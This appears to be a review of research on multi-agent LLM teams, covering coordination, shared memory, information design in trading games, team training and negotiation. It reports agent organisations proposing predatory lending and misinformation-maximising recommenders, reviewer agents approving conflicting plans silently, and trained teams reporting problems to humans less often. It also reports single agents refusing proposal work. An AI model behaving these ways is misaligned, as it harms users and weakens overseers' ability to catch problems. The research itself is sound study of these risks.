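In ten of the tasks, a consultancy writes a business proposal. These tasks draw on cases in which US federal agencies took action against real companies. In the other two, a software team builds a system. One is a news recommender, where false articles tend to get more views. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

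Every result gets a business score and an ethics score from 0 to 1. For the proposals, a language model gives both scores, judging ethics by principles adapted from the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, the ethics score depends on the share of false articles recommended or the share of sepsis cases missed.

In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target the most profitable customers, on the grounds that this would be predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The organisation of agents, also running Opus 4.1, proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

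This table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents on average:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | +0.10 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

The tasks give harmful choices a higher business score, so "more effective" and "less aligned" are partly the same finding. A single agent that refuses to write a proposal gets a perfect ethics score and a low business score. But with Opus 4.1, refusals explain only about 22% of the ethics gap on the proposals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing their source also found those from organisations less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents. That gap of 0.34 was somewhat smaller than the 0.43 from the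 language model's ratings of the same proposals.

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and give two explanations. First, dividing the work gave many agents a task too narrow to raise ethical questions. Agents that made financial projections or searched the web rarely considered the purpose of the proposal, while a single agent saw the whole problem. Second, agents that did object had little influence. Other agents ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them and continued with the agents still taking part.

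Having agents review each other's plans didn't reliably help either. In one run of the news task, an agent sought approval for a plan that would recommend as much misinformation as possible. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced method, but approved the plan without mentioning that the two conflicted.

The gap was similarly large with Claude Sonnet 4, but there was no consistent gap with the GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in an organisation, and GPT-5 Mini's organisations were less effective than its single agents because they often failed to send emails in the right format.

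With Opus 4.5, the gap between single agents and organisations nearly disappeared on the proposals and the sepsis task, mainly because the organisations behaved better. On the news recommender, both recommended less misinformation than with Opus 4.1, but they improved by the same amount, so the gap stayed the same.

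## Which changes to messages, memory or training help?

Many remedies tested so far suited a single situation. For example, a lead agent ranked overnight jobs, or agents were blocked from ordering dinner while they had unread messages. Developers might help almost any team by giving agents a shared record, controlling what each agent sends or learns, or training the models to work with others.

### A notebook for planning trips

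Agents in a long conversation tend to lose exact details such as flight numbers and hotel names. *Analyzing Information Sharing and Coordination in Multi-Agent Planning* (Ou, Vaduguru and Fried, 2025) tests whether a notebook prevents this. In its benchmark, TravelPlanner, agents plan trips of three to seven days from a database of about four million entries. A plan passes only if it meets all the user's requirements, such as a budget, and all the common-sense ones, such as a reasonable route.

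Four expert agents look up transport, hotels, restaurants and attractions. Each sees only its own search results and posts its proposals in a conversation that all the agents can read. The experts' search results also go into the notebook automatically. A compiler agent then writes the plan from the notebook and the conversation, and a critic helps it revise. The experts never read the notebook. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes agents reading it before they propose anything, which doesn't match this design.

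Ou and colleagues also added an orchestrator, an agent that chooses which expert speaks next. Without it, each expert speaks once, in a fixed order. With it, the team can return to an earlier choice. If the only restaurant with vegetarian food breaks the budget, for example, the orchestrator can go back to the transport expert for a cheaper flight. These are the shares of plans that passed:

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
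|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.25% | 7.5% |
| Team without a notebook, fixed order | 1.25% | Not reported |
| Team with a notebook, fixed order | 5% | 15% |
| Team with a notebook and an orchestrator | 6.25% | 25% |

The best-known result, the rise from 7.5% to 25%, is for Claude Sonnet 4. With that model, the orchestrator added 10 points, more than the notebook and the division of work combined. With GPT-4o, dividing the work didn't help until the team had a notebook. Meiklejohn's conclusion that the notebook helps more than the orchestrator is true for GPT-4o but not for Claude Sonnet 4.

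All the pass rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests 80 tasks. If so, the orchestrator raised GPT-4o's total by only one plan, while the full team raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 6 to 20. Ou and colleagues don't report token use, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

The drops in errors fit what each change was meant to do. The notebook reduced errors from invented details by 18%. The orchestrator returned most often to the transport and hotel experts, and plans failed 11.0% of hotel requirements, down from 24.5%. However, more conversations ran out of steps before producing a plan. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of tasks that ended with a plan fell from 96.25% to 87.5%.

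Scores on TravelPlanner have since risen sharply. According to *TREK* (2026), the benchmark's original GPT-4-Turbo agent passed 0.6% of tasks. *TriFlow* (2025) reports passing 91.1% of 180 tasks with GPT-4o, the same model Ou and colleagues' team of agents used to reach 6.25%. TriFlow separates searching from planning, then allows up to eight rounds of corrections. The task sets may differ, but a gap this large suggests that the notebook solved only a small part of the problem.

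### Adding facts and changing things

*CodeCRDT* (2025) traces shared memory to systems such as Hearsay-II, from 1980, whose parts worked together through a common "blackboard". Such a record is easy to share if agents only add to it. Meiklejohn explains this with the CALM theorem from distributed computing, which states that programs can reach consistent results without coordination if and only if new information never overturns an earlier conclusion.

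For example, "someone is busy at 10" stays true whatever messages arrive later. Agents have to hear from everyone before they rely on "nobody is busy at 10", because the next message can make it false.

*CoAct* makes a similar distinction with two rules for teams that have no leader:

1. Agents search and reason independently, and write short notes on anything relevant to the decision in a shared memory.
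2. Before any action that changes the shared environment, they stop and choose the action together.

Otherwise, each agent keeps its ordinary loop of reasoning and acting. CoAct outperformed a single agent, parallel agents without messages, and a team with unstructured communication. The tests covered mathematics, web research, financial analysis, and helping users with tasks that change stored data. CoAct also got more benefit per token from communication than free discussion did. The second rule can do little in mathematics because the agents share almost nothing that they could change, so any benefit there probably comes from the notes. Adding agents or using a stronger model didn't always increase the advantage.

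Work on shared code shows why the second rule might be needed. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) gave coding agents conflicting requirements. One agent with all the requirements and the final tests succeeded 98% of the time. Agents working in parallel, each with only its own requirement, succeeded 38% of the time even with those tests. Taking turns can avoid such clashes, but it becomes impractical when hundreds of developers each send an agent to the same codebase. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore use concurrency control, the classic methods for managing simultaneous changes to shared data.

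### Which messages are worth sending?

Letting agents message each other may not help on its own. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) gave every agent on a team a tool for messaging the others. Teams using the Sol and Terra models scored about the same with or without the tool, and teams using the weaker Luna model scored 4.4 to 7.1 points lower with it. Most messages were status reports to a lead agent that would have received each worker's result anyway.

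*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested more specific changes, using decisions built from real contracts, tax rules, company filings, medical papers and code. For each decision, the researchers identified the smallest set of facts needed to make it. Across eight models, success was 22.9 points lower when these facts were split among a team than when one agent had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the agents had to find the facts in longer documents.

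On two sets of legal tasks, increasing the message limit from 32 to 128 tokens raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, but 256 tokens gave no further gain. Coordinators that asked narrow questions missed facts when one agent held several of them. Replacing the questions with "It is your turn to contribute" removed the extra disadvantage of one agent holding several facts.

Deleting messages had the largest effect. In 44 tax problems, some agents held necessary facts and others had only irrelevant documents. The final decision was right 21.2% of the time when based on everyone's messages, and 68.9% after the researchers removed messages from agents without a necessary fact. When these agents had no documents to report on, removing their messages made no significant difference. Irrelevant reports can therefore do a lot of harm, but a real team wouldn't know in advance whose messages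 to remove.

### How much should a trader know?

Irrelevant facts can mislead agents that share a goal, and when agents have competing goals, even relevant, true facts can make the result worse. *Who Should Know What* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested information design, the choice of which participant learns what, with ten models in three economic games, mostly with copies of one model playing each other. Each agent tried to maximise its own gain, and any extra information the researchers gave the agents was true.

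In one game, two agents swap two kinds of goods. Each knows its own values for the goods, and may also learn either how the other agent ranks them or the other agent's exact values. In one example with Claude Sonnet 5, the best outcome was a swap of two units for two. When the agents knew only their own values, they swapped one unit for one and got half the possible gain. When they also knew each other's rankings, they made the best trade. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent got two units for one, which was better for that agent but reduced the total gain to 75% of the maximum.

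Another game is an auction in which three buyers and three sellers all name prices at the same time. The rules match the highest bid with the lowest asking price, and the pair trades if the bid is at least the asking price. Suppose a buyer values an item at $80 and it costs the seller $40. They will trade if the buyer bids $70 and the seller asks $50. But if each knows the other's limit and tries to take most of the $40 surplus, the buyer may bid $50 while the seller asks $70, and they miss a trade that would have benefited both.

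The table shows the gains agents achieved, as a share of the maximum. In the auction, "rankings" means agents knew the order of the buyers' values and the sellers' costs.

| Game | Model | Rankings | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping goods | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Swapping goods | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Swapping goods | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Swapping goods | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
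| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

Exact values can help agents find a better trade, but they also help each agent demand more of the gain. In the swapping game, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 had little room to improve on the trades they found with rankings, while GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 had much more. With ten kinds of goods, good trades were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4%.

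The third game was bargaining over one item. Erdogan and colleagues scored an agreement by how evenly it divided the surplus:

score = 4 × (buyer's value − price) × (price − seller's cost) / (buyer's value − seller's cost)²

If a buyer values a bicycle at $100 and the seller's cost is $60, a price of $80 scores 1, a price of $70 scores 0.75, and no deal scores 0. With up to six messages, seven of the ten models scored higher on average when they were given the exact values than when they were told only whether a profitable deal was possible.

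With GPT-5.1 and four messages, exact values raised the agreement rate from 70% to 93.3%, but the average score of the agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24. One side usually got nearly all the surplus, so whether this result is worse depends on whether the aim is to complete more sales or to split the surplus more evenly.

Exact values were also useful to a mediator that looked for the deal with the largest total gain. Its results were close to the best possible in the same markets where agents negotiating directly did better with rankings. A real mediator would have to get the values from the traders, who might misreport them.

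### Training a team on one reward

Better rules have limited effect if the models have learned mainly to work alone. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would start training them as teams. Its first argument is that agents benefit from working in parallel. For example, Anthropic's multi-agent research system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test, though it used about 3.75 times as many tokens.

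Agents that work in parallel need one another's findings and may change the same files, so they have to coordinate. In 2025, developers often coordinated them with prompts that fixed their roles and even how many helpers to start. Epoch AI expected such prompts to disappear, as "let's think step by step" did once training improved the models. It argued that companies had the computing power to let agents learn to coordinate by trial and error, and that agents working on a task could decide how to divide it better than developers could in advance. Epoch AI acknowledged that teams cost more and that some tasks don't divide well, but it thought most economically important tasks would.

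In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to act as a chief executive that can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents use the same model and share files and a message board. During training, every agent's actions get the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward. A time limit makes parallel work worthwhile, and a penalty discourages the chief executive from hiring too few specialists.

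After training, the organisation with up to eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Its average score across all 16 was 3.6 points higher. It scored 39.0% on difficult mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8% for the model alone, but did worse on a set of hard software repairs, with 23.5% compared with 27.5%. Two other models without this training did worse as organisations than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, which supports Epoch AI's view that agents can learn to coordinate.

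But extra computation accounts for much of the gain. A single agent that thought for longer, using as many output tokens as the organisation, achieved about four fifths of the gain. Eight independent agents scored about as well as the organisation when a selector chose among their answers. The organisation had a clearer advantage in speed. Its estimated running time was about a third of the single agent's and just over half of the independent agents'.

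Training also raised the share of runs in which agents reviewed one another's work from 40% to 67%. The agents still refused nearly all harmful actions, but in two of three safety scenarios they became less likely to report problems to humans. Zarov and colleagues suggest that this is because the training reward gave no credit for reporting, though they didn't test that explanation.

In TeamGym, the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, using only GPT-5.5's score for the team's final decision. The first two rows of this table come from a team with a coordinator that learned alongside the other agents, and the rest come from a team without a coordinator.

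| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, the type used in training | 12.0% | 22.4% |
| Merger agreements, a new type | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Company filings, a type used in training | 21.9% | 41.1% |
| Long financial documents, teams of two or three | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Long financial documents, new teams of four | 33.5% | 41.1% |

The training transferred to larger teams but not to merger agreements, where decisions barely improved even though the coordinator had learned to question every agent. In the team without a coordinator, much of the gain came from the conversation. On 40 problems, using the trained agents' conversations raised scores by about 7 points, whether the original or the trained model made the final decision. Training only the model that made the decision gave no significant gain.

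### Which agent earned the reward?

If every agent receives the team's reward, an agent that did nothing gets as much credit as one that solved the problem. Suppose agents A and B each discover the same cause of a software fault, either discovery is enough to fix it, and agent C contributes nothing. If the team earns a reward of 1, all three agents receive 1.

| Method | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
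|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the team's reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask how much reward would be lost without each agent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses the second method. That method gives no credit to C, but also none to A or B, because each makes the other unnecessary. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join. Whichever of A and B joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets half.

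Computing the Shapley value exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires the result of every team the agents could form. Three agents can form 8 teams, counting the empty one, but nine can form 512 and 20 can form more than a million. Even estimating the value from samples takes too much computation for large industrial teams, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026).

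*Stronger-MAS* (2025) uses less compute and gives each agent a reward for its own role in addition to the team's shared reward. In a team with a coder and a tester, the shared reward is the proportion of tests that the program passes. Kimi K2.5's developers trained only the lead agent and kept the helpers fixed, partly because it was hard to assign credit to individual agents.

Avalon-M1 shows that giving every agent the same credit can still work. Training usually compares 16 attempts at the same task and reinforces what agents did in the better ones. A useless habit should appear about as often in good attempts as in bad ones, so its credit should average out over enough attempts. This takes a lot of data, and the method can work poorly when rewards are rare. *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic* found that a central critic, a model that helps judge the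 whole team's progress during training, made little difference on short tasks with frequent rewards but helped on tasks that were longer or had rare rewards.

### Learning to bargain

An agent that bargains for one user has its own reward, so there is no credit to divide. But a badly chosen reward can still teach it the wrong thing. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate negotiations by DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning in negotiations against GPT-4.1. These are its average shares of the surplus as a buyer when it reached a deal:

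| Stage | Against GPT-4.1 | Against o3-mini, not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.4% | 11.2% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 36.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 11.6% |

Imitation worked well even against an unfamiliar opponent, though the model closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning brought the number of deals back up but erased the gains from imitation. During this training, the agent earned no points for the outcome whether it sensibly walked away or accepted a loss, so it had little reason to refuse a bad deal. When no profitable deal with o3-mini was possible, the model sold at a loss in 0.25% of cases after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

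Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used a reward that does penalise losses:

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

One study trained a Qwen3 buyer with 30 billion parameters against an untrained seller running on the same model. If the buyer had a budget of $100 and the seller's cost was $60, the buyer earned a reward of 0.75 for buying at $70, 0 for walking away, and −1 for offering more than its budget. At first the buyer opened close to its budget. It then learned to open very low, which led to many failed negotiations, and later learned to concede and persuade. After training, it captured more surplus than models over ten times its size, and the training carried over to hostile sellers and to stronger ones it hadn't met.

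In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu and Chen (2026) trained a seller facing several buyers with private budgets. The seller learned to find the buyers willing to pay most, and its strategies also worked with new negotiating styles and different budget ranges.

Training can also carry over when agents know different things than they did in training. *Used Car Salesbots* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer in a market where the seller lacked some information. The buyer then did better in all four versions of the market tested, although it gained most in the one it had trained in. When only the price is at stake, though, the buyer gains at the seller's expense, so much of the advantage might disappear if both sides used equally well-trained agents.
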